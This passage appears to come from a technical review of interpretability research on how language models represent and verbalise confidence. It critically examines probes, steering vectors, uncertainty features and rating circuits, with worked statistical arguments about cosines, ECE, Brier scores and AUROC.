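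Accuracy was less predictable in these analyses than in the main probe. The part of its R² that Miao and Ungar attribute to accuracy alone was between 0.17 and 0.28, compared with 0.55 for the main probe. The compression or the choice of questions could explain the difference. But the analyses used matched activations for the two concepts, which may have come from a prompt other than the answer-only one. If so, the prompt could have caused some of the drop, and a direct comparison of prompts would be worthwhile.

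### How unusual a low cosine is

Low cosines are also common between directions that represent the same property on different tasks. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) computes a direction for correctness from fifty labelled examples per task and finds that the directions for different tasks are nearly perpendicular. A direction for correctness on mathematics is therefore a poor guide to correctness on other tasks.

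Directions for stated confidence seem to generalize better across datasets. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three reasoning models, each with 32 billion parameters, and built a direction for each of five datasets in each model. Within each model, the directions for any two datasets had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. Miao and Ungar also found that a confidence direction from MATH shifted ratings on their other three datasets.

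If both patterns hold in the same model, a single confidence direction cannot align closely with the accuracy direction for every task. The squared cosines between one direction and several perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so with four perpendicular accuracy directions, the confidence direction must have a cosine of 0.5 or less with at least one of them. Some separation between confidence and accuracy could therefore arise because the model expresses confidence in the same general way across tasks, while the features that predict success differ from task to task.

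*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that activations just before an answer predict both stated confidence and token probability. This is also compatible with the separation, because an activation vector has thousands of dimensions and can contain two largely unrelated signals. Those activations predicted correctness only modestly well, with a peak AUROC of 0.59.

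No one seems to have independently replicated the orthogonality result yet. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) cites it as evidence that models fail to report what they represent, and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites it as background, but neither retests it.

### Why one study gives both 0 and +0.26

Miao and Ungar also compared contrast directions, which are differences between the mean activations of two groups, such as cases with high and low ratings. Under the rate-only prompt, the cosine between the contrast directions for accuracy and stated confidence was as high as +0.26. This is compatible with the cosine below 0.04, which was between regression weights, because regression weights and differences of means measure different things.

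Suppose that accuracy and stated confidence each depend on a component of their own, with variance 1 and weight 1. Both also depend on a shared component, perhaps related to the length of the problem, with variance 3 and weight 0.2. If the components are independent, the weight vectors are

(0.2, 1, 0) and (0.2, 0, 1),

and their cosine is 0.04/1.04, or about 0.04. The difference between the means of high and low cases is proportional to each weight multiplied by the variance of its component, which gives

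(0.6, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 1).

The cosine is now 0.36/1.36, or about 0.26, so the same activations can produce both reported figures. The correlation between accuracy and stated confidence in this example is only 0.11, so a cosine of +0.26 between contrast directions need not mean that ratings are a useful guide to accuracy.

### What the reversal to −0.63 means

Under the joint prompt, the cosine between the contrast directions was as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar take the reversal as a sign that the joint prompt disrupts the confidence direction and makes ratings less accurate. Both +0.26 and −0.63 are extremes, so the typical change is probably smaller than the difference between them.

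The angle can also reverse without the accuracy signal weakening. If activations vary equally in every direction and the rating is a linear function of them, the cosine between the two directions equals the correlation between the rating and the accuracy signal. With a cosine of +0.26, a question with an above-average accuracy signal gets a higher rating than one with a below-average signal 62 per cent of the time. With a cosine of −0.63, this happens only 21 per cent of the time. The accuracy signal is the same in both cases, so a probe would recover it equally well.

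A real model's activations vary much more in some directions than others, so the cosine can differ greatly from the correlation. Real ratings under joint prompts don't seem as misleading as those in the example. In Seo and colleagues' joint prompts, stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, but it did not rank them in reverse. They used factual and multiple-choice questions, so mathematics could be different. Still, much of the −0.63 may come from a component that varies a lot between problems but has little to do with whether the model solves them.

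The angle between contrast directions therefore cannot show whether the joint prompt damages the accuracy signal. Testing that requires the comparison described earlier, between a probe transferred from the answer-only prompt and a new one trained on the joint prompt. Some evidence suggests that asking for a rating does not affect performance itself, since Zhang and colleagues found no change in accuracy on eight tasks when they removed that request.

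### Whether reasoning could cause it

Miao and Ungar call the disruption "reasoning contamination". They suggest that training optimises models heavily for solving problems but much less for assessing themselves. When a model has to do both, it might treat strong activations associated with effort as a sign of engagement with the problem, even though they indicate difficulty. The model would then be most overconfident on the problems that are hardest for it.

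However, their joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution. Because of causal attention, the written reasoning cannot influence the rating unless the model ignores the instruction and solves the problem first. The accuracy probe also reads activations from before the reasoning, at the end of the prompt. A contrast measured while the model writes its solution could reflect the reasoning, but by then the model has already given its rating. At most, the joint prompt could affect the rating by making the model prepare to solve the problem.

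A simpler explanation is that the prompts end differently. The rate-only template ends with "Confidence:", so the model should write the number next. The joint template ends with the format for the answer, and a model that follows it would first write the label "Confidence". Activations at the end of the two templates therefore serve different immediate purposes. Chat models add a marker for the start of the reply after either template, so the last token is the same, but the text before it still differs. The rate-only prompt also tells the model not to solve the problem, while the joint prompt tells it to.

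Two changes to the design would help separate these explanations. The first is to add a prompt that asks for a rating and then for an unrelated task of similar length, such as translating the problem. If the cosine also reversed under that prompt, reasoning would not be the cause. The second is to read the activations after the word "Confidence:" in the model's own reply to the joint prompt, where the next token is the number, as it is under the rate-only prompt.

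### Ratings that do follow reasoning

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* finds that ratings improve once a model has solved a problem, with the largest improvement in mathematics. This suggests that written reasoning does not generally worsen self-assessment. The paper also tested probes that predict correctness from activations at the last token of each rating prompt, in five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. At most layers, these probes had lower calibration error after the solution than before it.

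The best probe predicted correctness better than the rating did, both before and after the solution. In mathematics, its AUROC was higher by 0.05 before the solution and 0.07 after it, and in logical reasoning by 0.09 and 0.15. When a model is asked for its confidence, its activations evidently still contain some information about correctness that the rating does not reflect. The study has no answer-only condition, though, so it cannot show whether they would contain more without the request. Its prompts also ask for the rating separately from the solution, so a joint request might still degrade that information.

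Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models stated better calibrated confidence in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The models also differ in training, so reasoning may not account for all of the advantage. Still, this result is hard to reconcile with a general tendency for reasoning to contaminate ratings.

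Cheng and colleagues show that models have a direction for stated confidence that can be used to change their ratings even in the middle of long reasoning. They located the sentences in which a model proposed an answer, inserted the start of a sentence about its confidence in that answer, and read the rating from the probabilities of the digits 0 to 9. For each dataset, they derived a direction by contrasting 100 high ratings with 100 low ones. Ratings differed by 4.3 to 6.1 points, depending on the model, between adding the best direction and subtracting it. They did not compare this direction with one for accuracy, so we cannot tell from their result whether the ratings are faithful.

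### Notes that dictate the rating

Miao and Ungar needed a wide range of ratings to build their steering vector for stated confidence, so they used eleven versions of the rate-only prompt, all but one with an added note. In the most cautious version, they told the model to "Assign confidence below 20 for most problems", and in others they asked for moderate or high confidence. They adjusted the notes in a pilot study with the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, which has not had instruction training.

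Notes of this kind make it hard to tell what the vector represents. The activations behind low ratings come mainly from prompts that require low ratings, so the vector may encode the instruction to sound unsure. Steering with such a vector would still change the rating, probably on any dataset, so neither result shows that the vector represents the model's own assessment of a question.

The design also makes a low cosine with accuracy more likely. If every question appears with every note, and the note determines most of the rating, easy and hard questions are about equally common in the high and low groups. Subtracting one group's mean from the other's then cancels most of the signal about difficulty, including any that the model would normally use for its rating. This objection does not apply to the four subspace analyses, because Miao and Ungar used the notes only for the steering vector.

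It may also affect the comparison between prompts. The notes appear only with the rate-only prompt, so a confidence direction from the joint prompt must come from ordinary differences in ratings between questions. If the +0.26 uses the vector from the notes, the change to −0.63 reflects a different source of variation as well as a different prompt.

Cheng and colleagues' direction avoids this problem because they gave no instructions about how high the rating should be. It also worked when they asked for a number from 1 to 100 or for "low", "medium" or "high", so it does not just encode a particular set of digits. One could test Miao and Ungar's vector for compliance by building a second vector from the same questions without any notes and measuring the cosine between the two. This requires ratings that vary enough without the notes, which some models do not produce. For example, Ghosh and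 colleagues found that the base version of Qwen2.5 7B used essentially two of their five confidence labels, "certain" and "no idea".

Miao and Ungar found that vectors from base models shifted the ratings of the corresponding instruction-tuned models, though less strongly in Mistral. They conclude that later training preserves the confidence direction. But if the vectors mostly encode compliance with the notes, training may instead preserve the direction for following an instruction to sound more or less sure.

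### Separating the two tasks and steering the rating

Miao and Ungar's remedy uses one pass to estimate accuracy and another to produce the rating. In the first pass, the probe predicts the model's accuracy on a question before the model answers. Isotonic regression then rescales these predictions, without reversing their order, to match observed accuracy on separate validation questions. The rescaled prediction is the target rating for the question.

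In the second pass, the model sees the rate-only prompt, and the researchers steer its activations towards the target rating. To choose the steering strength, they measure the average rating on validation questions at strengths from −2 to 2, in steps of 0.1, and use these measurements to find the strength that should produce the target. An easy question might need little steering, while a question on which the model is overconfident would need its rating steered down. The final rating is the average of 50 steered responses.

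On MATH, the steered ratings had a much lower ECE than the ordinary ones. They also did better than SteerConf, an earlier method that uses cautious and confident prompt wordings.

| Model | Ordinary ratings | SteerConf | Two-pass steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 |

The improvement shows that the activations contain a usable estimate of accuracy before the model starts its solution, and that steering can make the model state a chosen level of confidence. It does not show that the model can use this estimate on its own, because an external probe extracts the estimate and steering makes the model report the probe's prediction. One could get much the same result more easily by printing the prediction next to the answer.

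The Brier score, here the average squared difference between the rating and the model's accuracy on each question, is a stricter test than ECE, which ignores how well ratings distinguish between questions. Mistral's Brier score fell from 15.9 to 2.1. If the steered ratings explained 55 per cent of the variance in accuracy, as the main accuracy probe did, a constant rating equal to the model's average accuracy would have a Brier score of 2.1/0.45, or about 4.7. On that assumption, about four fifths of the improvement would come from correcting the average level of confidence, and the rest from distinguishing between questions.

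Miao and Ungar argue that separate passes keep problem-solving from interfering with the rating. Their method's success is not evidence for this, because the method also replaces the model's own judgment with the probe's. A better test would compare unsteered ratings from the rate-only and joint prompts on the same questions. If interference is the problem, the rate-only ratings should be better than the joint ratings at distinguishing problems the model can solve from those it cannot.

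Training offers another way to bring an estimate of accuracy into the rating. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* trains Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to state a percentage based on how many of ten sampled answers were correct. The preregistered version failed, but without a filter on the training data, the model's ratings separated right from wrong answers well on new questions. Because the filter was removed after the first result, this finding needs confirmation. If it holds up, a model can learn to express such an estimate without a probe and steering at each question. However, training may create a new link between accuracy and the rating instead of restoring one that the prompt had disrupted.

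## Do hedges, abstentions and numerical ratings rely on the same features?

A model can express doubt by hedging, by abstaining or by giving a low rating. If the same features produce all three, a fault in ratings probably affects hedges too. If each form has its own features, a model could rate its confidence at 90 per cent and still hedge. The weak agreement between formats that Ghosh and colleagues measured does not settle which is true, because a model could convert one internal signal into words and numbers inconsistently.

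### A puzzle with and without a definite answer

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared hedges, abstentions and numerical ratings in Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, using short puzzles. In one puzzle, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case. The certain version rules out the white and black cases, while the uncertain version rules out only the black one. Both then ask whether the stamp is in the yellow case. The correct answer is "it is" for the certain version and "it might be" for the uncertain one.

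The model answered 150 certain and 300 uncertain puzzles under each of three prompts. The table's last two rows cover the uncertain puzzles.

| | Hedge | Abstention | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer from the available information | The same, but say "I don't know" if the answer cannot be determined | Rate confidence in the answer from 1 to 5 |
| Words supplied to start the reply | "The stamp" | None | "Confidence:" |
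| Overconfident errors | 14% | 27% | 80% |
| Errors corrected by tripling 20 features | 32 of 34 | 30 of 82 | 1 of 241 |

The hedging prompt is neutral because it mentions neither confidence nor doubt. The other two are uncertainty prompts. The researchers identified the 20 features under the neutral prompt, so their experiment tests whether the features behind spontaneous hedging also produce doubt when a prompt asks for it.

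The error rates are not strictly comparable. The rate for hedging excludes 61 replies that listed the possible cases or repeated the clues. The rate for ratings counts only a 5 as certain, so even a 4 counts as doubt. The rating prompt also doesn't ask for an answer, so it is unclear what the rating refers to. A model that treated "it cannot be determined" as the answer could reasonably give a 5, so some of the 80 per cent may be due to the ambiguous prompt.

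### How the researchers chose the features

Mazzaccara and colleagues used transcoders for layers 20 to 29 and worked only with puzzles that the model had got right. They first looked for features that respond differently to the two kinds of puzzle, measured by Cohen's d:

d = (mean activation on certain puzzles − mean activation on uncertain puzzles) / standard deviation.

A feature counted as specific to uncertainty if its d was below −0.2. This threshold is lenient, because if activations were normally distributed, a feature with a d of −0.2 would separate the two kinds of puzzle with an AUROC of only Φ(0.2/√2), or 0.56.

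A feature can respond to uncertain puzzles without affecting the reply, so the researchers estimated how strongly each of the 500 most selective features promotes "is" or "did", or "might" or "could", as the next word. They ranked the features on both selectivity and this effect, and excluded any that responded to one kind of puzzle but promoted the wording suited to the other. Many of the remaining uncertainty features had labels such as "possible" and "variations of could", which suggests that they are output features in Arad and colleagues' sense.

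The model's hedging depended heavily on the top 20 uncertainty features. When the researchers halved these features' activations, the share of correct replies on the uncertain puzzles fell from 99 to 39 per cent, and when they set them to zero, it fell to zero. Random features had no such effect. Removing the top 20 certainty features didn't change the replies to the certain puzzles. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model writes assertively by default and hedges only when a small group of uncertainty features overrides the default. Consistent with this, when the model wrongly wrote "is", only 44 per cent of the uncertainty-specific features were active, at about two thirds of their usual strength.

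The researchers chose these features because they made "might" and "could" more likely on the same puzzles, so the size of the effect is less impressive than it looks. A better test of what the features represent is whether they also work under the other two prompts.

### From hedging to abstention

Tripling the features' activations corrected 94 per cent of the hedging errors and 37 per cent of the abstention errors. The abstention result is fairly good evidence of shared features, since "I don't know" contains neither "might" nor "could". The same features also raised accuracy on translated puzzles, from 44 to 57 per cent in Italian and from 64 to 71 per cent in Chinese. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that steering along a confidence direction can also shift abstention in Gemma 3, so a link between abstention and other expressions of doubt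 is plausible in more than one model.

However, Mazzaccara and colleagues boosted the features only on puzzles the model had got wrong. A boost that made the model answer "I don't know" to every puzzle, including the solvable ones, would have corrected just as many errors. They also compared removing these features with removing random ones, but made no such comparison for boosting.

Another of their experiments partly addresses this concern. They asked the model about probable and improbable events, such as whether someone could eat soup using a bucket, and set the 20 features to the levels they had reached in the puzzles, or up to five times higher. For improbable events, answers became steadily less certain as the strength rose. For probable events, only answers that were already just somewhat certain changed, and the change didn't grow with strength. The features therefore do not seem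 to add doubt indiscriminately, at least when the model answers in words.

### Why the ratings hardly moved

The result for ratings, 1 in 241, doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the features generalise across all three ways of expressing uncertainty. The researchers call the effect on ratings negligible and attribute this to saturation. On the puzzles with rating errors, the model assigned an average probability of 0.95 to a rating of 5, so the features had little chance of changing the most likely rating.

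Saturation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the hedging condition, boosting raised the average probability of an uncertain word from 0.11 to 0.95. In log-odds, that is a change of

ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.11/0.89) ≈ 5.0.

The features evidently had a much smaller effect on the digits than on the hedging words. If the boost had lowered the log-odds of a 5 by the same amount, the average probability of 0.95 would have fallen to about 0.11, and most of the ratings would have changed. Many of the probabilities may have been very close to 1 and so harder to shift, but then others must have been well below 0.95 and should have changed easily.

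One possible reason is that the features were mostly inactive under the rating prompt. The boost multiplies existing activation, so it has no effect on a feature that is off. The average rating drifted downwards as the boost increased, so at least some of the features must have been active, but the researchers do not report how active. Setting the features to fixed levels, as they did for probable and improbable events, would show whether the rating responds once the features are on.

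The rating could also be produced by separate components. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found something similar in models that judge texts. Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two sentences at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers traced which components affected the output in each format. Of the 17 attention heads they analysed for this model's grammar judgments, three served both formats, nine served only the ratings and five served only the yes-or-no labels. The shared components were mostly in the middle and late layers, and the format-specific ones were near the end. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the model makes one judgment and then converts it to each format through separate components.

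This is only an analogy, because judging a text differs from judging one's own answer. But it suggests how hedges and ratings could share an assessment even though the 20 features barely affect ratings. Mazzaccara and colleagues chose features that promote "might" and "could", which may belong to the part of the network that turns an assessment into words. Searching for features that respond to uncertain puzzles under all three prompts, regardless of which words they promote, would be more likely to reveal a shared assessment if there is one.

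### Doubt about the evidence and doubt about one's knowledge

In the uncertain version of the stamp puzzle, the clues don't settle the answer. The model needs no knowledge beyond the text, and "might" is the correct answer rather than a hedge on an answer that could be wrong. A model that writes "is" has reasoned badly, but it may have no internal sign of the error. The sotorasib question has a definite answer, which the model may not know. The puzzles don't measure the model's intrinsic confidence that it knows an answer, so the 20 features could represent incomplete evidence and have little to do with whether the model's own answers are right.

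Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, provide some evidence on how far different kinds of doubt overlap. They also studied Qwen3-4B, mostly with its written reasoning turned on, and compared three reasons to abstain: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or the request is harmful. For each reason, they wrote 64 pairs of questions that differed only in the relevant phrase. One pair asked for the release date of the film *Casino Royale*, with and without the year that identifies the version. Another asked for the author of a real novel and of an invented one. They then computed an abstention direction for each reason by taking the difference between the mean activations on the two sides of the pairs.

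At the layers where steering worked best, the cosine between the directions for ambiguity and missing knowledge was 0.16, compared with 0.19 for missing knowledge and harm and 0.09 for ambiguity and harm. Random directions in this model's 2,560 dimensions would have cosines of about 0.02 in magnitude, so the overlap is real but small. The cosines may be low partly because the ambiguous questions and the questions about invented things also differ in wording. The directions also come from different layers. However, they are differences of means, so they avoid the problems that affect probe weights.

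Despite the low cosines, steering along the direction for one abstention reason often changed abstention for another. When asked about a film role that doesn't exist, the model originally said it did not recall the character, but with the harm direction subtracted, it invented an actress. Random vectors had no effect. The small overlap between directions may be enough to explain why steering along one affected abstention for another reason. Itai and colleagues added or subtracted 16 units of a direction, which at a cosine of 0.19 also moves the activation about 3 units along the other direction. They report visible effects even at low strengths.

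The puzzles' uncertainty probably resembles ambiguity. If so, the features that Mazzaccara and colleagues found may contribute only modestly when the model lacks knowledge. A simple check would be to see whether the same features are active on factual questions that the model answers wrongly.

### The components behind inflated ratings

Zhao and colleagues studied ratings of factual answers, where the uncertainty does concern the model's knowledge. As described earlier, their models answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. To measure the preference for high ratings before the model writes one, they calculated

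L = (mean logit of 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99) − (mean logit of 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30),

using the first token of each number. A positive L means that the model leans towards high ratings. For Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA, the average in the cases they analysed was 10.05, which makes a typical high rating about 23,000 times as probable as a typical low one.

The researchers then replaced the model's wrong answer with the true one and measured the change in L. The change in L correlated with the change in the stated rating (0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama 3.2 3B), so L is a reasonable stand-in for stated confidence. For the rest of the analysis, they kept only the questions on which L fell sharply, where the model was confident in its wrong answer and much less confident in the true one.

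To find the components responsible, they used a method called EAP-IG, which gives each connection between two components a score:

score = (what the first component sends after the wrong answer − what it sends after the true answer) × (sensitivity of L to what the second component receives).

They averaged the sensitivity over several steps between the two runs because a single measurement can miss a component whose effect has levelled off. A component's score is the sum of its connections' scores, and the highest-scoring components form the circuit.

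In Qwen, these were almost all feed-forward layers in the last third of the network. In Llama, they included two attention heads in layers 13 and 14 and feed-forward layers throughout. A circuit of 3,000 connections, less than 0.6 per cent of the total, recovered at least 70 per cent of the difference in L between wrong and true answers, and larger circuits recovered more than 85 per cent. Removing the 3,000 connections reduced L itself by 74 to 79 per cent. These results are good evidence that the circuit drives the high ratings on the selected questions.

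### Overlap across questions and wordings

Zhao and colleagues repeated the search on three sets of questions. In each model, any two sets shared eight or nine of their top ten components, even though the sets included both multiple-choice and free-form questions. Some of the shared components may matter little, however. In Llama, the first feed-forward layer ranked in the top ten for all three sets, but removing it alone had no effect on the two sets where the researchers tested this.

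They also reworded the request for a rating, using Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA.

| Request | Mean change in L with the true answer | Top-ten components shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | −7.07 | 10 |
| How certain the model is that the answer is correct | −10.63 | 8 |
| How sure it is on a scale from 0 to 100 | −3.75 | 7 |
| How likely it is that the answer is accurate | −3.35 | 6 |

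The overlap is well above what would result from picking components at random from Qwen's more than 600 attention heads and feed-forward layers. That baseline is again too weak, because eight of the ten components in the original circuit are among the last 12 feed-forward layers. Two requests that each used eight of those 12, chosen at random, and had nothing else in common would share 5.3 components on average. The overlap of six for the last wording is barely higher.

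A better comparison is with the circuit behind the model's choice of answer, which the researchers traced on the same questions. It shared only about three of its top ten components with the circuit for ratings, while the three rewordings all shared more. But choosing an answer doesn't involve writing a number, so the answer circuit would lack components that simply help to produce high numbers. Asking for an unrelated rating, such as how formal the answer sounds from 0 to 99, would show whether the rating circuit is specific to confidence.

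The method's variability also makes the overlaps hard to interpret. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) confirms that EAP-IG can find different circuits in different samples of the same kind of data, and treats different prompt templates separately because they activate distinct circuits. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), part of the problem is that researchers must choose a cutoff, such as the top ten components, and small changes in the scores can move components across it. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many components two random halves of their questions share under the same wording. If they shared eight, the first rewording would have made no measurable difference.

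Feldhus and colleagues found that, for judgments of texts, paraphrasing the instructions changed the circuits about as much as splitting the data in half did. Only renaming the labels of the prompt's fields had a clearly larger effect. Zhao and colleagues used a related but different method, so their circuits may be more or less stable than these.

Another test, which doesn't require counting components, is to run the circuit found with one prompt on the data from another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) does this for variants of several tasks. It compares how much of the model's behaviour the transferred circuit recovers with how much a circuit found on that data recovers. The same test on confidence prompts could show that two wordings have interchangeable circuits even if their top-ten lists differ. It could also show that the circuits are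 not interchangeable even if the lists match, since a shared feed-forward layer may use different features under each wording.

Different rating scales seem to produce similar assessments, at least in larger models. Cheng and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model rate its own answers to competition mathematics problems from 0 to 9, from 1 to 100, and as low, medium or high. All three scales ranked the answers in a similar order. Numbers and labels agreed much less in Ghosh and colleagues' study, but their models were smaller and rarely gave low ratings.

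This overlap is between different requests for ratings. Zhao and colleagues did not trace the circuits behind hedges or abstentions, so their results cannot show whether those circuits share components with the ones behind ratings.

### What the circuit responds to

Even a single wording can involve more than one circuit. On some questions, replacing the wrong answer with the true one raised L instead of lowering it. The circuit for these questions relied more on attention heads, and none of its top ten components were in the original circuit. The researchers take this as evidence that the original circuit is specific to overconfidence. But it also means that the high overlap across datasets and wordings applies only to questions where the replacement lowered L, and that ratings don't all rely on one fixed set of components.

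The circuit also does not detect whether an answer is true. Replacing Qwen's wrong answer with the true one reduced L by 8.50 on average, and replacing it with a different, plausible wrong answer reduced L by 7.71. Both replacements gave the same top ten components. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's confidence depends on what it said rather than on what is true.

They go further and suggest that the model's real uncertainty fails to reach the circuit for ratings. Their evidence is that this circuit does not resemble the one for choosing an answer and, in their view, does not look like one that adapts to the task. But different components can carry the same information, as when one part of the network stores an assessment and another reads it.

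The substitution results could even be evidence that the rating uses the model's intrinsic confidence. Every substitute appears in the model's own turn, so nothing in the prompt marks it as someone else's answer. The model can distinguish it from the original only by how well it fits what the model would have generated, which is close to what answer probabilities measure. A fall in L is therefore expected if the rating draws on an intrinsic signal that happens to be wrong on these questions. Correlating L with the probability of each substituted answer would test this directly.

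### Whether recalibrated ratings show better self-knowledge

Zhao and colleagues used the circuit to lower the ratings in two ways. Mean ablation replaces the output of each of the top ten components with a fixed average. Steering subtracts a multiple of the average difference between the wrong-answer and true-answer runs. Both methods greatly changed Llama's ratings on PopQA.

| Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
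|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Steering, α = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, α = 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Steering, α = 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |
| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |

The Brier scores here compare each rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a single outcome: 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a share a of the answers is right and every answer gets the rating a, the score is

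a(1 − a)² + (1 − a)a² = a(1 − a).

If Llama answered about 20 per cent of the questions correctly, giving every answer a rating of 20 would score 0.16, so the settings with the lowest ECE, which scored 0.161, did no better than that. If it answered 30 per cent correctly, a constant rating of 30 would score 0.21, and a score of 0.161 would show that the ratings distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

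The table suggests that the ratings had become nearly constant. Two quite different interventions gave the same score of 0.161, and steering harder barely changed it. The milder setting of 0.5 had a worse ECE but a better Brier score, so it probably kept some information about which answers were right that the stronger settings lost.

Most of the improvement could also have come from lowering every rating by the same amount. If the original ratings were too high in every bin, the average rating exceeded the accuracy by 0.570. Subtracting that gap from every rating would reduce the Brier score to 0.495 − 0.570², or 0.170, without changing how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. (Some ratings might fall below zero, but raising those to zero would only improve the score.)

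Qwen2.5-3B may have kept slightly more information. Its original ratings on PopQA averaged 66.1 and had an ECE of 0.492, which implies an accuracy of about 17 per cent if these ratings were also consistently too high. The best steering reached 0.130, slightly better than the 0.14 that a constant rating would score at that accuracy.

Platt scaling, a standard method for adjusting ratings after the model has written them, fits a smooth curve that converts each rating into a probability. It gave a lower ECE than the researchers' best steering result in all four combinations of model and dataset they tested. For Llama on PopQA, ECE was 0.008 with Platt scaling and 0.020 with steering. As long as the curve rises, Platt scaling keeps the ratings in their original order, so it can't make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Fitting the curve requires labelled answers, but the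 results show that ECE can fall this far without any improvement in self-knowledge.

Zhao and colleagues do not report AUROC before or after their interventions. Seo and colleagues report a large increase in AUROC with their training method. An increase like that would show that a model's ratings had become more informative about its answers.

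## Does asking for confidence alter the answer probabilities or their calibration?

A request for confidence can change an answer's probability only if it comes before the answer, so any damage should appear under joint prompts. The simplest test is to run the same questions with and without the request. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on their 30 models with eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or picking the funniest misspelling of a film title. They measured intrinsic confidence as the probability of the chosen option, calculated with a softmax over only the options.

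The researchers gave the 16 base models two worked examples before each question and used two wordings of the request for these models. They gave the 14 instruction-tuned models the request and the answer format in a system prompt.

| | Base, request 1 | Base, request 2 | Base, no request | Tuned, request | Tuned, no request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0 = guessing, 1 = perfect) | 0.405 | 0.413 | 0.405 | 0.367 | 0.370 |
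| Mean answer probability | 0.569 | 0.596 | 0.617 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Spread of answer probability | 0.108 | 0.112 | 0.125 | 0.119 | 0.112 |
| ECE of answer probability | 0.140 | 0.129 | 0.122 | 0.286 | 0.294 |

The figures that the paper calls variances are probably standard deviations, because probabilities with a mean of 0.875 can't have a variance above 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.109.

Asking for confidence did not significantly change accuracy in any comparison. In base models, both wordings of the request lowered the mean answer probability and its spread, but only request 1 significantly raised the ECE. In instruction-tuned models, none of the four measures changed significantly. According to the main text, asking for confidence does not meaningfully disturb the probabilities, but according to the appendix, it may have a modest effect in base models.

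Zhang and colleagues say that only the request varies, but the prompts they print differ in other ways. Request 1 comes with a paragraph of instructions that the prompt without a request lacks, including one to pick the closest option if unsure. Request 2 gives the cleaner comparison because it adds little more than a question about the answer and its score, plus a rating in each worked example. Its effects are smaller. It lowered the mean probability by 0.021, less than the 0.027 difference between the two requests.

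The researchers also tuned the ratings in the worked examples, which could have hidden a loss of accuracy. They tried many values on three of the eight tasks, found that the values affected accuracy, and chose ones that balanced accuracy against the correlation between stated and intrinsic confidence. Untuned ratings might lower accuracy more.

### What the null result can exclude

A non-significant difference is good evidence of no effect only if its confidence interval is narrow. Dividing each mean difference by its t-statistic gives the standard error. For the ECE of instruction-tuned models this is

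(0.286 − 0.294) / (−0.57) ≈ 0.014,

so the 95 per cent interval for the effect of asking runs from about −0.036 to +0.020. The data therefore make an average rise in ECE of 0.03 unlikely, but they can't exclude one of 0.01. For accuracy the interval extends roughly 0.04 in each direction. The true intervals are probably wider, because related models answered the same questions and their results are not independent.

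An average near zero can also hide large changes in opposite directions. With 14 models and eight tasks there are 112 pairs of results, so the standard deviation of the change in ECE across pairs is about

0.014 × √112 ≈ 0.15.

Some of this variation is sampling noise, since each task had at most 200 questions. To measure that noise, Zhang and colleagues drew 500 random subsets of 200 questions from larger pools for five of the tasks. The median difference between a subset's result and the pool's was about 0.025, and about 94 to 95 per cent of the differences were within 0.10. Noise of this size is unlikely to explain a standard deviation of 0.15, so changing the prompt probably improved calibration considerably for some combinations of model and task and worsened it for others.

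Sample size matters more for a single model on a single task. With 200 questions and accuracy near 50 per cent, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so a small loss of accuracy could easily go unnoticed.

None of the four measures shows whether the probabilities still rank right answers above wrong ones.

### The same answer after different prompts

Kim and Kang measured ranking for five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, 20 combinations in all. Each model first answered under a joint prompt that asked for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They then kept that answer and its correctness label fixed and calculated the answer's token score, the geometric mean of its token probabilities, when different texts preceded it.

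The token score's average AUROC was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the joint prompt, and it rose in all 20 combinations. Answer probabilities were thus much more informative after the joint prompt, but the request for confidence may not be the reason, because the prompt also includes instructions on how to answer. Kim and Kang therefore added the prompt's parts one at a time. In each row of this table, the model's reply begins with the label "Guess:".

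| Prompt before the answer | AUROC of token score | Mean token score |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.611 | 0.229 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.719 | 0.582 |
| Joint prompt without the request for a probability | 0.759 | 0.663 |
| Full joint prompt | 0.757 | 0.732 |

Asking for a probability changed the AUROC by −0.002, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.007 to 0.004. An interval this narrow is much stronger evidence of no effect on ranking than a non-significant result alone, at least on average for these models. The improvement came from telling the model to answer briefly and in a set format. A model given only a question may begin with a full sentence, which lowers the probability of a short answer whether or not that answer is right.

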